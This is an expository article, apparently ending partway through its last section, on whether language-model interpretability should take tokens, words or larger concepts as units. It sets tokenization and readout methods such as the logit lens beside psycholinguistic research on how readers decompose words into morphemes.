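# Choosing the units of analysis for reading concepts out of language models: tokens, words or larger concepts

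## What are tokens, words and concepts, and how is a model's internal state read?

The unit of analysis is whatever a study treats as one item when it cuts up text, labels something inside a model or intervenes on it. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network computes to make that prediction, and much of this work involves giving readable names to long lists of numbers. Researchers have to choose whether each name should describe a token, a word or a larger concept. Models take in and produce tokens, which are often whole words and often parts of words. People more naturally talk about words, or about things like black holes that take two words to name. Psycholinguists have faced a similar problem for about fifty years in debating whether readers recognise a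 word like "unhappiness" by its parts or look it up whole.

### How text becomes tokens

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into them before the model receives it. The tokenizer usually uses byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled words outside them poorly, so Sennrich and colleagues wanted to build rare words from smaller pieces.

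The procedure starts from single characters, plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. To cut up new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the learned merges in order.

One of the paper's toy examples has a text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e + s occurs nine times (six in "newest", three in "widest"). So do two other pairs, and the published code breaks ties by taking the pair it counted first. With a dot for the end-of-word mark, the first eight merges come out like this:

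| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |

After eight merges, the tokenizer would split "lowest", a word that never occurs in the toy text, into "low" and "est". This matches the word's grammatical parts only by luck. The same merges turn "newest" into a single token but leave "widest", which has the same grammatical structure, in four pieces: "w", "i", "d" and "est". The only relevant difference is that "newest" is twice as common in the text.

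Real vocabularies, which are larger, also divide words without regard to grammar. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (Nair and Resnik, 2023) gives the example of "decomposition", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "dec", "om" and "position". A linguist would split it into "de", "compos(e)" and "(i)tion". None of GPT-2's three pieces matches these, and "position" is misleading because it is an English word but not a meaningful part of "decomposition".

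Sennrich and colleagues also stopped merges from crossing word boundaries, for efficiency, so their method can never make "black hole" one token, however often the two words occur together.

### Morphemes, words and concepts

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or a grammatical function. "Talkers" has three: "talk", "-er" and "-s". A complex word has more than one morpheme. Spelling alone does not reveal a word's morphemes. Booij (2010) identifies them from patterns across pairs of words, such as "talk" and "talker". Many English nouns consist of a verb plus "-er" and mean someone who does what the verb describes, so each of those nouns has an internal structure. "Finger" also ends in "er", but English has no verb "to fing", so its "er" is not a morpheme.

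"Word" is harder to define. The usual definition for readers of English, the letters between two spaces, relies on spacing, which is weak evidence about language. Haspelmath (2011), in *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, points out that European scribes wrote without spaces until about a thousand years ago, and that Chinese and Japanese writers still do. Where spaces exist, they can be arbitrary. English speakers write "solar system" and German speakers write *Sonnensystem*, but it would be odd to conclude that the term expresses two ideas in English and only one in German.

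Speakers of a language can also disagree about what counts as a word. Haspelmath cites a small test with six speakers of Kharia, a language of eastern India, who could read Hindi. They disagreed about the number of words in each of the twelve sentences, and for one sentence their counts ranged from one to four.

Linguists have proposed many criteria for identifying words without relying on spaces. The best known, proposed by Leonard Bloomfield in 1933, defines a word as the smallest form that can stand alone as an utterance. "Firewater" fails that test because "fire" and "water" can each stand alone, while "to Lagos" counts as one word because "to" cannot. Haspelmath examines ten criteria and finds that none is both necessary and sufficient, and that no combination of them picks out the units linguists write as words. Being stored in memory as a single entry doesn't distinguish words from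 phrases either, since people must also learn the phrase "spill the beans" as a whole.

Not everyone thinks this is a serious problem. On a linguists' mailing list, Dryer (2017), in *wordhood*, agreed about the grammatical criteria but replied that descriptions of languages mostly rely on sound, using properties such as stress. But sound-based criteria can conflict too. In Turkish, for example, stress and vowel harmony mark out different stretches of speech. Haspelmath later proposed a definition that lists free-standing minimal forms, clitics (dependent items such as the English possessive "'s"), roots and compounds, and conceded that it might seem unnatural. Cecchini (2025), in *Quid verbumst?*, tried this definition on Latin for Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates the grammar of sentences in many languages, and reported that the project's contributors still disagree about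 what a word is. Most experiments that read models' internal states use the orthographic word, the one between spaces. This is a reasonable convention for English, as long as researchers don't treat it as a finding about what a word is.

"Concept" is the least precisely defined of the three terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" and adds that philosophers dispute almost everything else about them. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, stresses that thinkers can recombine them. For example, someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and could use either in another thought. Researchers who study language models usually use the term less strictly, to mean roughly any object, property or idea that a model's internal state carries information about. Naming such a concept may take one word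 or several, and some have no settled name.

### Reading the state between input and output

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At every token position the model maintains a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because each layer reads it and adds something to it instead of replacing it:

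$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes. The vector starts out holding little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it determines the prediction of the next one. To make that prediction, the model rescales the final vector and compares it with each row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

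The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, tried applying that last step too early. Take the vector from a middle layer, pretend it is the final one, and see which tokens come out on top:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the logit lens ("logits" are the scores before softmax). On GPT-2, the results made sense surprisingly often. In one example, the input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, up to "We train GPT-3, an aut". The next token was "oregressive", completing "autoregressive". The lens gave "oreceptor" in the middle layers and "oregressive" in later ones. Both labels are meaningless without the preceding "aut".

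The lens was not guaranteed to work, because a network could compute the same predictions while rotating the vector at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. The post suggests that it works because layers only add to the stream and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, so the vector tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. This holds better for some models than for others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Later lenses add a correction for each layer. The J-lens, for instance, scores each token by a vector's average effect on the model's current and later outputs. nostalgebraist also warned that the stream probably holds information that scores over tokens cannot express, which such corrections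 would not fix.

One reason to expect this is that researchers generally think of the stream's contents as features. A feature is a direction in vector space that stands for one property or concept, and a common hypothesis is that each vector is a sum of a few features from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to learn that set from examples. A feature need not line up with any token's row, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) offers some evidence that many do not. Oskin built a transformer whose internal units are easy to inspect. Most of the units he examined in its feed-forward layers responded selectively to some identifiable property, but only about half produced output that decoded to a recognisable category of tokens. The rest tended to be the more abstract ones. The architecture is unusual, so the proportion may not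 carry over to ordinary models.

Researchers can also change the stream while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction $v$, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and see how the output changes. A common way to get $v$ is to average the model's vectors over texts that have a property and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

A swap test is more specific. It measures how much of concept A's direction and how much of concept B's direction a vector contains, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model was using A to reach its answer, the answer should change to the one that fits B. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" showed up strongly in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they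 swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". A successful swap is hard to explain if the concept was present in the vector but played no part in the answer, a possibility that a readout alone can't rule out.

### Three places to choose a unit

A researcher therefore has to make three separate decisions about units, and it is easy to assume that making one settles the other two.

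One decision is how to divide the text into positions. By default, the tokenizer determines the division, because the model keeps one vector per token. A researcher can choose a different division, for example by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a word or by reading only the vector of the word's last token.

Readouts also differ in which labels they can produce. The logit lens can produce only the tokens in the vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors, and it needs its set of labels in advance, according to a chapter on lens methods from the Bau Lab. A probe trained to identify parts of speech, for example, can produce only part-of-speech labels.

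Researchers also have to decide which directions in the space count as items for steering or swapping. These might be the directions that belong to single tokens, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or a vector derived for a whole phrase.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example of how much tokens, words and concepts can differ. The model Llama-3.1-8B has to complete a sentence by naming the boundary around an object whose gravity is so strong that light cannot escape. The answer is "event horizon", and the natural way to reach it is to work out first that the object is a black hole.

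The phrase "black hole" never occurs in the text, so it has no position there. Written out, it would take up at least two. The J-lens, which like the logit lens can only produce tokens, ranked "black" eighth at layer 24, but that label fits black coffee equally well. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" gives a vector for the phrase, but "hole black" gets the same vector because a sum does not depend on order. Gong and colleagues instead derived a single direction for the whole phrase from the model's processing of it. When they ranked phrases and tokens on the same scale, "black hole" came first. The same concept is therefore two or more items, a fragment, or exactly one item, depending on which of the three decisions one considers.

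The procedure returns a direction for any string of words, sensible or not, so a vector for "black hole" does not show that the model treats black holes as one thing, or that the first two answers are artefacts of the tokenizer. Gong and colleagues provide better evidence. When they swapped the directions they had derived for such phrases, the models' answers moved toward the ones that fit the replacement. This result still does not show whether the model was using one item or several that occur together.

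## Do people recognise words by their parts or as wholes?

Psycholinguists infer how people store words in memory from how quickly they respond to them. The differences are usually a few hundredths of a second. Fifty years of these experiments have produced good evidence that readers split many complex words into morphemes before they could know whether the split makes sense. People also respond faster to whole words, and even whole phrases, that they have met often. The main dispute is over what this speed-up means, because a reader who looked words up by their parts might show it too.

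### Three accounts of the mental lexicon

Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, proposed that readers take prefixed words apart before looking them up in the mental lexicon, their memory for words. On this account, someone who sees "unhook" strips off "un-", finds the entry for "hook", and then checks that the two go together. The same applies when the stem isn't a word by itself, so "rejuvenate" is stored under "juvenate". One attraction of this account is that the lexicon needs fewer entries, since a single entry for "mit" could serve "emit", "omit", "commit" and "permit". Theories in which readers take every complex word apart before looking it up are called full decomposition theories.

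Brian Butterworth argued for the opposite view, full listing, in 1983. He thought people store every word as a separate entry, including predictable forms such as "sings", because the meanings of derived words are too irregular to work out by rule. Manouilidou (2025), in *Experimental approaches to morphology*, repeats his example of "induce". The verb can mean to persuade someone, to cause something, to produce a current or to infer from cases, but "inducible" applies only to causing and inferring.

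Full listing does not easily explain new words, or slips of the tongue such as "expection" for "expectation", where a speaker adds a real ending to a real stem. Butterworth answered that people also know some rules and use them when they can't find a word in the list. He also allowed entries to record where morphemes meet, as in "sing-s", so even his theory gives words some internal structure.

Most later theories are dual-route accounts, in which people can recognise words either whole or by their parts. Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues proposed in the 1980s that readers recognise familiar words whole and use morphemes for unfamiliar ones. Frauenfelder and Schreuder objected that if the whole word always becomes active first, the parts are only a backup, and the theory is hard to distinguish from Butterworth's. They and Harald Baayen preferred a race model, in which both processes start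 at once and the reader uses whichever finishes first.

### Evidence that readers split words

In a lexical decision experiment, people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. Taft and Forster measured how long people took to reject nonwords such as "juvenate" and "pertoire". "Juvenate" is "rejuvenate" without its prefix, while "pertoire" is "repertoire" without its first two letters, which are not a prefix. People took longer to reject "juvenate", which makes sense if memory contains an entry for it that the reader has to find and then rule out. With a prefix added to both strings, people were still slower to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire". Some real words showed similar interference. "Vent" is both a word and the stem of "invent", and people were slower to classify words like this when the stem was more common than the free-standing word.

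Leon Manelis and David Tharp suggested in 1977 that people might store common fragments whether or not they are morphemes. Stems like "vive" turn up in several words ("revive", "survive"), and on average the stems in the experiment were more common than the fragments Taft and Forster compared them with, such as "lish" from "relish". Taft (1979), in *Recognition of affixed words and the word frequency effect*, replied by going back to pairs in which the stem was no more common than the fragment. People had taken 794 milliseconds to reject the stem "nihilate" (from "annihilate") and 693 to reject the fragment "tagonize" (from "antagonize"). For "bezzle" and "igrate" the times were 772 and 673. The largest gap, 972 against 697, was between "whelm" and "tures", but "whelm" is a rare English word, so that pair is a poor example. These few pairs are weak evidence against the frequency explanation.

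A bigger weakness is the reliance on nonwords. Butterworth already accepted that readers could fall back on morphemes when they meet something new, so slow responses to "dejuvenate" are weak evidence of how people normally read "rejuvenate".

Masked priming avoids this problem by using real words that the reader usually doesn't consciously see. A row of hash marks appears, followed by a lower-case word (the prime) for about 40 or 50 milliseconds, and then an upper-case word (the target). The person makes a lexical decision about the target. If responses are faster than they are after an unrelated prime, processing the prime must have helped the person recognise the target. Because the prime appears so briefly, this processing must happen early.

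Rastle, Davis and New (2004), in *The broth in my brother's brothel*, used this method to compare three types of word pair. "Cleaner" and CLEAN share a stem. "Corner" looks like "corn" plus "-er", but its meaning is unrelated to corn. "Brothel" contains "broth", but "-el" isn't an English suffix. With 62 participants and 50 targets of each type, the primes sped up recognition by 27, 22 and 4 milliseconds. Words like "corner" therefore helped almost as much as words like "cleaner". Overlap in spelling can't explain this, since words like "brothel" also contain the whole target but barely helped. The usual interpretation is that readers split off anything that looks like a suffix and only later work out whether it is one. When the prime is shown for long enough that people can see it, words like "corner" no longer help.

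Lupker and Spinelli (2023), in *An Examination of Models of Reading Multi-morphemic and Pseudo Multi-morphemic Words*, repeated the experiment with 124 students and 36 of the original targets of each type. They then gave 98 other students a more sensitive version called sandwich priming, in which the target appears for 33 milliseconds before the prime. This partly activates the target before the prime arrives, which usually makes priming effects larger. The table shows the time saved in each experiment.

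| Type of pair | Rastle and colleagues | Lupker and Spinelli, same method | Lupker and Spinelli, sandwich priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaner, CLEAN | 27 ms | 27 ms | 45 ms |
| corner, CORN | 22 ms | 27 ms | 23 ms |
| brothel, BROTH | 4 ms | 11 ms | 5 ms |

The original pattern replicated well. In the sandwich version, however, only the pairs with a true shared stem benefited, so early processing must be at least partly sensitive to the difference between "cleaner" and "corner".

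None of the models that Lupker and Spinelli considered can easily explain both sets of results. According to the two decomposition models among them, "brothel" doesn't help, unlike the nonword "brothic", because it is a word itself and competes with "broth". "Corner" would compete with "corn" in the same way, except that the apparent suffix "-er" suppresses the competition. But if this explanation were complete, showing CORN beforehand should have increased the benefit from "corner" too. Lupker and Spinelli still think the data best fit a decomposition account in which suffixes have their own representations.

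Researchers have also argued for years about whether the words in some of the "corner" pairs, such as "archer" with ARCH and "fruitless" with FRUIT, are unrelated in meaning. Beyersmann and colleagues got the same pattern in 2016 with tighter control over meaning. In 2008, Rastle and Davis reviewed the experiments in Indo-European languages and found virtually no advantage for true stems when the prime lasted less than 60 milliseconds. Several later experiments did find one, and in some of them pairs like "corner" and CORN showed little priming. It seems safe to say that readers often split words on the basis of spelling, but meaning may also play a part at that stage.

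Readers must do more than strip letters from words, because they also connect forms that stripping letters wouldn't relate. "Fell" speeds up recognition of FALL more than "full" does, although "full" is just as similar in spelling. *Morphology and the mental lexicon* (Embick, Creemers and Davies) cites this result alongside studies that combined priming with recordings of brain activity. In those studies, the irregular "gave" primed "give" and the regular "dated" primed "date".

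Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce, millisecond by millisecond, gives more direct evidence about timing. *Evidence for Early Morphological Decomposition in Visual Word Recognition* (Solomyak and Marantz, 2010) used MEG to record nine people reading words such as "taxable" and "tolerable". About 170 milliseconds after a word appeared, the brain's response varied with how common the word's suffix was and how likely the whole word was given its stem. This was true even of words like "tolerable", whose stem, "toler", is not a word. The sample is small, but the timing agrees with the priming experiments.

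This evidence strongly suggests that readers use morphemes at least sometimes. It doesn't show whether they always do, or whether someone who splits "cleaner" into "clean" and "-er" also stores the whole word in memory.

### Evidence that people store wholes

People recognise common words faster than rare ones, which is one of the most reliable findings about reading. A complex word such as "sized" has two frequencies that could matter. Its surface frequency is how often that exact form occurs, and its base frequency is how often its stem occurs in any form, including "size", "sizes" and "sizing". Base frequency should affect recognition speed if readers look up stems, and surface frequency should if they look up whole forms.

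Taft tested this in three lexical decision experiments, each time holding one frequency constant and varying the other. For instance, "sized" and "raked" each occurred four times in the word count he used, but the forms of "size" occurred 154 times in total and those of "rake" only 15 times. He did the same with prefixed words. "Reproach" and "dissuade" are equally rare, but "approach" is much more common than "persuade", so "proach" is a more common stem than "suade".

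| Held constant | Varied | Example of the faster group | Example of the slower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface frequency | Frequency of the stem under different prefixes | reproach (group mean 747 ms) | dissuade (794 ms) |
| Surface frequency | Base frequency | sized (558 ms) | raked (607 ms) |
| Base frequency | Surface frequency | things (526 ms) | worlds (561 ms) |

Both frequencies mattered. We would expect the first two results if readers look up stems, and the last if they look up whole words.

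Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, studied nouns that form their plural with the regular ending "-en". Some nouns are more common in the singular, like "bride" in English, and others in the plural, like "peas". Readers recognised the singular faster than the plural when the singular was more common, but there was no difference when the plural was more common. Studies of Italian, French and English found the same pattern. If readers always built the plural from the singular, they should recognise the plural more slowly for both kinds of noun, so Baayen and colleagues concluded that people store common plurals whole.

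They found no surface-frequency effect for Dutch verbs, which they attribute to "-en" being mainly a verb ending. A reader who strips "-en" from a noun has to resolve a conflict between a noun stem and what looks like a verb ending. Storing the plural whole avoids that delay. Verbs don't create this conflict. If this is right, people may store one regular form whole and assemble another with the same ending, depending on which is quicker.

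In *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections* (1999), Maria Alegre and Peter Gordon looked for the frequency at which English speakers start to store regular inflected forms. They found surface-frequency effects only for forms that occur more than about six times per million words. Manouilidou suggests that the threshold depends on how rich a language's morphology is.

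Frequency also affects how quickly people recognise phrases. In *More than words*, Inbal Arnon and Neal Snider (2010) asked people to decide whether four-word sequences were possible in English. People responded faster to frequent sequences, such as "don't have to worry", than to rarer ones, such as "don't have to wait", and the frequencies of the separate words and shorter sequences did not account for the difference. The effect had no frequency threshold, appearing among rare, middling and common phrases. The meaning of "don't have to worry", unlike that of "spill the beans", is predictable from its words. These results give some reason to question the standard interpretation of surface-frequency effects, which is that people store the item whole. On that interpretation, people store an enormous number of ordinary phrases. Anyone who finds that implausible needs another explanation of the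 effects, and it might apply to words as well.

### How a race between two routes works

On the race account, a reader starts looking up the whole word and taking it apart at the same moment. The time needed is whichever is shorter:

$$T = \min(T_{\text{whole}},\; T_{\text{parts}})$$

A toy version shows how this can produce both of Taft's frequency effects. Suppose each route gets faster as the thing it looks up gets more common, and that using parts costs an extra $c$ milliseconds for splitting the word and putting it back together:

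$$T_{\text{whole}} = 700 - 50\log_{10}F_{\text{surface}}$$

$$T_{\text{parts}} = 700 - 50\log_{10}F_{\text{base}} + c$$

The times below use invented constants, with $c$ set to 40. The frequencies are per million words. Those for "sized" and "raked" are Taft's, and those for the two plurals are made up.

| Word | Surface frequency | Base frequency | Whole-word route | Parts route | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
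| A plural like "peas" | 90 | 100 | 602 ms | 640 ms | Whole |
| A plural like "brides" | 10 | 100 | 650 ms | 640 ms | Parts |
| "sized" | 4 | 154 | 670 ms | 631 ms | Parts |
| "raked" | 4 | 15 | 670 ms | 681 ms | Whole |

The frequent plural is recognised as a whole and the rarer one by its parts. But a rare word can also be recognised as a whole if its stem is rare too, as happens with "raked". With these settings, the whole-word route wins whenever the exact form makes up more than about 16 per cent of the base frequency.

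"Sized" also comes out faster than "raked", as it did in Taft's experiment. So a base-frequency effect is compatible with a race and doesn't by itself show that readers decompose every word.

Raising $c$ from 40 to 60 slows the parts route for "brides" to 660 milliseconds, so the whole-word route is now faster for that word too. Baayen and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the Dutch nouns, whose ambiguous ending slows the parts route. Their model is more elaborate, but it has essentially one adjustable constant, the speed of the parts route. That matters because a two-route theory with many constants could fit almost any set of reaction times.

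A word's structure, as well as its frequency, can decide whether readers recognise it faster as a whole or by its parts. Manouilidou illustrates Frauenfelder and Schreuder's version of the race model with "conclusion" and "unfamiliar". Readers recognise "conclusion" faster as a whole, because it is common and adding "-ion" has changed the end of "conclude", which makes the stem harder to find. "Unfamiliar" is rarer and has clear boundaries between its parts, so recognising it by those parts is faster. In a later model, Schreuder and Baayen split recognition by parts into three steps: finding the morphemes, checking that they can go together, and working out what the combination means. On this model, "destruction" should take longer than "distraction", because "destruct" differs from the verb "destroy", while "distract" is already the verb.

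Whether people recognise a word by its parts or as a whole may also vary from reader to reader. Reifegerste, Meyer and Zwitserlood (2017) revisited the prediction about words like "brides" and "peas" with Dutch and German readers in *Inflectional complexity and experience affect plural processing in younger and older readers*. As the title indicates, the complexity of a language's inflections and the reader's experience both made a difference.

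### Frequency effects from putting parts back together

Taft explained the effect of surface frequency differently, without a second route. He compared the lexicon to a library, with an index for finding books and shelves that hold them. A reader of "likes" removes the "-s" and looks up "like" in the index, which takes an amount of time that depends on base frequency. The reader then confirms, at the shelves, that "like" and "-s" form a word, which is faster when the combination is common. Surface frequency therefore matters even though the reader never looks up "likes" as a unit. Taft admitted that he did not know what mechanism made the second step faster.

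Later decomposition theories call this step recombination. *Decomposition, lookup, and recombination* (Fruchter and Marantz, 2015) looked for it with MEG and found an effect connected with looking up the stem, followed by an effect of surface frequency. This order supports Taft, because a whole-word route starting at the same time as the parts route should produce an early effect of surface frequency. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an early whole-word effect could be too weak to detect.

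More evidence comes from words whose apparent parts are misleading. *Morphological Analysis in Sentence Reading* (1987) points out that a reader who strips prefixes automatically should be slow to recognise "relish", which only appears to begin with "re-". *It's hard to be talented* describes a similar case with suffixes. "Talented" looks like the past tense of a verb, but there is no verb "to talent". In two lexical decision experiments, people found such words harder than true past-tense forms such as "consulted", especially when the nonwords included strings like "infanted". The difficulty makes more sense if people split "talented" and then had trouble fitting a verb ending to a noun. Its resemblance to a verb form shouldn't have slowed them down if they looked it up as a whole.

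The same reply could apply to Arnon and Snider's phrases, because people who have often combined "don't", "have", "to" and "worry" may simply have become quicker at doing so.

But the recombination step narrows the difference between the two sides. If surface frequency affects this step, memory must keep some record of how often "like" and "-s" have occurred together, which is information about the whole word. Taft's more recent model explicitly includes an entry for each complex word at a level between form and meaning, although its spelling-level entries are only for morphemes. The remaining disagreement with dual-route theorists is largely about whether a reader can reach the whole-word entry without first recognising the parts.

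### Theories without morphemes or without words

Harald Baayen later moved away from both routes. In 2011 he and four co-authors published naive discriminative learning, a model that stores no forms for morphemes or whole words. Its inputs are single letters and pairs of letters, and its outputs are meanings such as HAND and PLURAL. During training, the link between a letter and a meaning gets stronger when they occur together and weaker when the letter occurs without the meaning. The model can learn that the "s" in "hands" goes with PLURAL, although nothing in it marks "-s" as a unit. Baayen and his co-authors argued that researchers should ask how a word's letters activate the right meanings, rather than how readers break the word into parts.

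The sandwich-priming results are a problem for this model. The model accounts for ordinary priming by blending the meanings that the prime and the target activate, weighting the prime at 0.05 and the target at 0.95. As Lupker and Spinelli point out, showing the target an extra time either leaves this blend unchanged or reduces the prime's weight. The benefit from "cleaner" should therefore have stayed the same or shrunk, but it rose from 27 to 45 milliseconds.

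Alec Marantz made a more basic objection in 2013. During training, the model is given the label PLURAL, which is the same for every plural noun. A child learning English gets no such label and only hears the word "hands", perhaps while seeing more than one hand. Marantz argued that PLURAL is an abstract grammatical feature of the kind that morphological theories propose. If he is right, the model still depends on morphology, even though it doesn't store morphemes as pieces of form.

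In *Moving away from lexicalism in psycho- and neuro-linguistics*, Alexandra Krauska and Ellen Lau (2023) object to the idea that speakers store words as single units. Standard theories assume that each item in the lexicon combines a meaning, a grammatical category and a form. Krauska and Lau use evidence from a wide range of languages to argue that grammatical processes work the same way inside words as between them, and that the surrounding structure partly determines both meaning and form. They propose that speakers instead store two separate sets of links, one between meaning and grammatical structure and the other between structure and form.

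On this view, units of form, grammar and meaning can have different boundaries. "Went" is a single form that expresses two grammatical elements, "go" and past tense, while "spill the beans" has several elements that share one meaning. Whether either counts as one item depends on which set of links is being considered. Krauska and Lau's argument is mostly about grammar and how people produce speech, so it doesn't directly explain the reaction times in reading experiments. It does suggest that the words experimenters count may not be stored in memory as units.

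### What "decomposition" can mean

Manouilidou, reviewing the field in 2025, doesn't declare a winner. She thinks the evidence shows that decomposition happens but not that it always happens. The results vary with the length and frequency of the words, the other items in the experiment, the task, the language and the reader. She also thinks researchers need finer questions than whether people decompose words, and Embick and colleagues have proposed some. They point out that theorists have used "decompositional" for several independent claims. The past tense "sang" illustrates them:

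| Question | Decompositional answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does memory contain grammatical features such as "past", distinct from sound and meaning? | Yes | Similarity in sound and meaning accounts for how words are related |
| Does a speaker combine "sing" with "past" to get the past-tense verb? | Yes | Memory holds "sang" with its tense already attached |
| Do "sing" and "sang" share an underlying form? | Yes, and a rule changes the vowel | Memory holds "sang" as a separate form |
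| Is "past" a piece in its own right, as a stem is? | Yes | It is a property of the word, which has no internal structure |

A theory can answer yes to some of these questions and no to others. For instance, it might hold that speakers combine "sing" with "past" every time but retrieve the form "sang" from memory. On that view, the form of "sang" is stored but its grammatical structure is not. Even the most thorough decomposition theories need some storage of this kind, since no rule about sounds turns "go" into "went".

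These distinctions make some familiar evidence less decisive. When "gave" primes "give", it could be because both words contain the same verb or because a rule derives one form from the other. Regular and irregular verbs should differ even under a full-decomposition theory, because people have to memorise something extra about the irregular ones. Such differences are therefore weaker support for dual-route theories than many researchers have taken them to be.

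Readers seem to split "corner" into "corn" and "-er", even though no theory in the table treats it as a complex word. Splitting a string of letters is therefore different from having a memory entry made of parts, and masked priming gives much better evidence about the splitting than about the memory entry.

A few experiments have tested whether people recognise suffixes as separate parts of words. "Darkness" speeds up recognition of "happiness" more than "harness" or "joy" does, so neither similar spelling nor related meaning alone explains the benefit. Results for inflections are more mixed. In Russian, researchers found this priming effect for several verb endings but no significant effect for several noun endings. In English, Goodwin Davies and Embick (2019) found that hearing "crimes" helped people recognise "trees" more than hearing "cleanse" or "crime" did. The comparison with "cleanse"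 makes it unlikely that the final "z" sound alone caused the effect, but the cause could still be the suffix itself, the grammatical feature "plural" or the idea of more than one thing.

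## How well do a model's tokens match the units people use?

Tokenizers choose tokens by frequency, while people seem to read at least partly by morphemes. Tokens and morphemes partly overlap because common strings such as "ing" are often morphemes. How much they overlap depends on whether one compares where they split words, what they indicate about meaning, or how well they predict human reading.

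### Token boundaries and morpheme boundaries

The most direct test compares the places where a tokenizer cuts a word with the places where a linguist would. Precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and recall is the share of morpheme boundaries that the tokenizer cuts. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

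*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) shows why recall alone is misleading. A tokenizer that splits "gathered" into eight single letters cuts between "gather" and "-ed", so its recall is perfect. But only one of its seven cuts is right, so its F1 is 0.25.

They scored tokenizers for 13 languages, each trained on a single language with a vocabulary of 50,000. Five of the results, in per cent, show the range:

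| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 47 | 70 | 56 |
| Turkish | 74 | 34 | 47 |
| English | 30 | 62 | 40 |
| Finnish | 19 | 35 | 25 |
| Portuguese | 12 | 22 | 16 |

In English, fewer than a third of the cuts fell on a morpheme boundary. The tokenizers used an alternative to byte-pair encoding that matches English morphemes somewhat better, so byte-pair encoding would probably have done worse. Language type doesn't predict the score very well. Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish all build long words by adding one suffix after another, but Hungarian ranked first of the 13 languages and Finnish ranked near the bottom.

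Larger vocabularies tend to make the match worse. *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (2026) scores how closely tokens correspond to grammatical features such as tense and number. When byte-pair vocabularies grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score across ten languages fell from 1.45 to 0.94. The score for English fell by about half, while the score for Hungarian hardly changed. The decline makes sense because each extra merge can join a stem to its ending.

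A model can also learn where to split words while it learns to predict text. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) reports that one such design generally matched morphemes better than byte-pair encoding. However, it needed more computation and did worse than ordinary tokenizers on Hebrew. Another design, which groups raw bytes and can join several words into one token, was more efficient but matched morphemes poorly.

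### Meaning in tokens that are not morphemes

A token can be informative without being a morpheme. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", and "encodified" into "enc", "od" and "ified". The token "enc" is not a morpheme, but it appears in several words related to codes, so a model could learn something from it.

Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, measured how common this is in 41 languages, using the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each language and tokenizer, they drew 100,000 pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", which both begin with "bat". They compared these with random pairs, such as "baton" and "dog", and with pairs that share a string of similar length, whether or not it is a token, such as "baton" and "glutton", which share "ton". They measured similarity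 in meaning with older word-vector models, which give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

Words that shared a token were more similar on average than words that shared some other string of matched length, and more similar than random pairs. In Tagalog, for example, the mean similarity was 0.201 for words sharing a GPT-4 token, 0.178 for words sharing a matched string and 0.135 for random pairs. Mean similarity for words sharing a token was therefore 49 per cent higher than for random pairs, but only 13 per cent higher than for words sharing a matched string.

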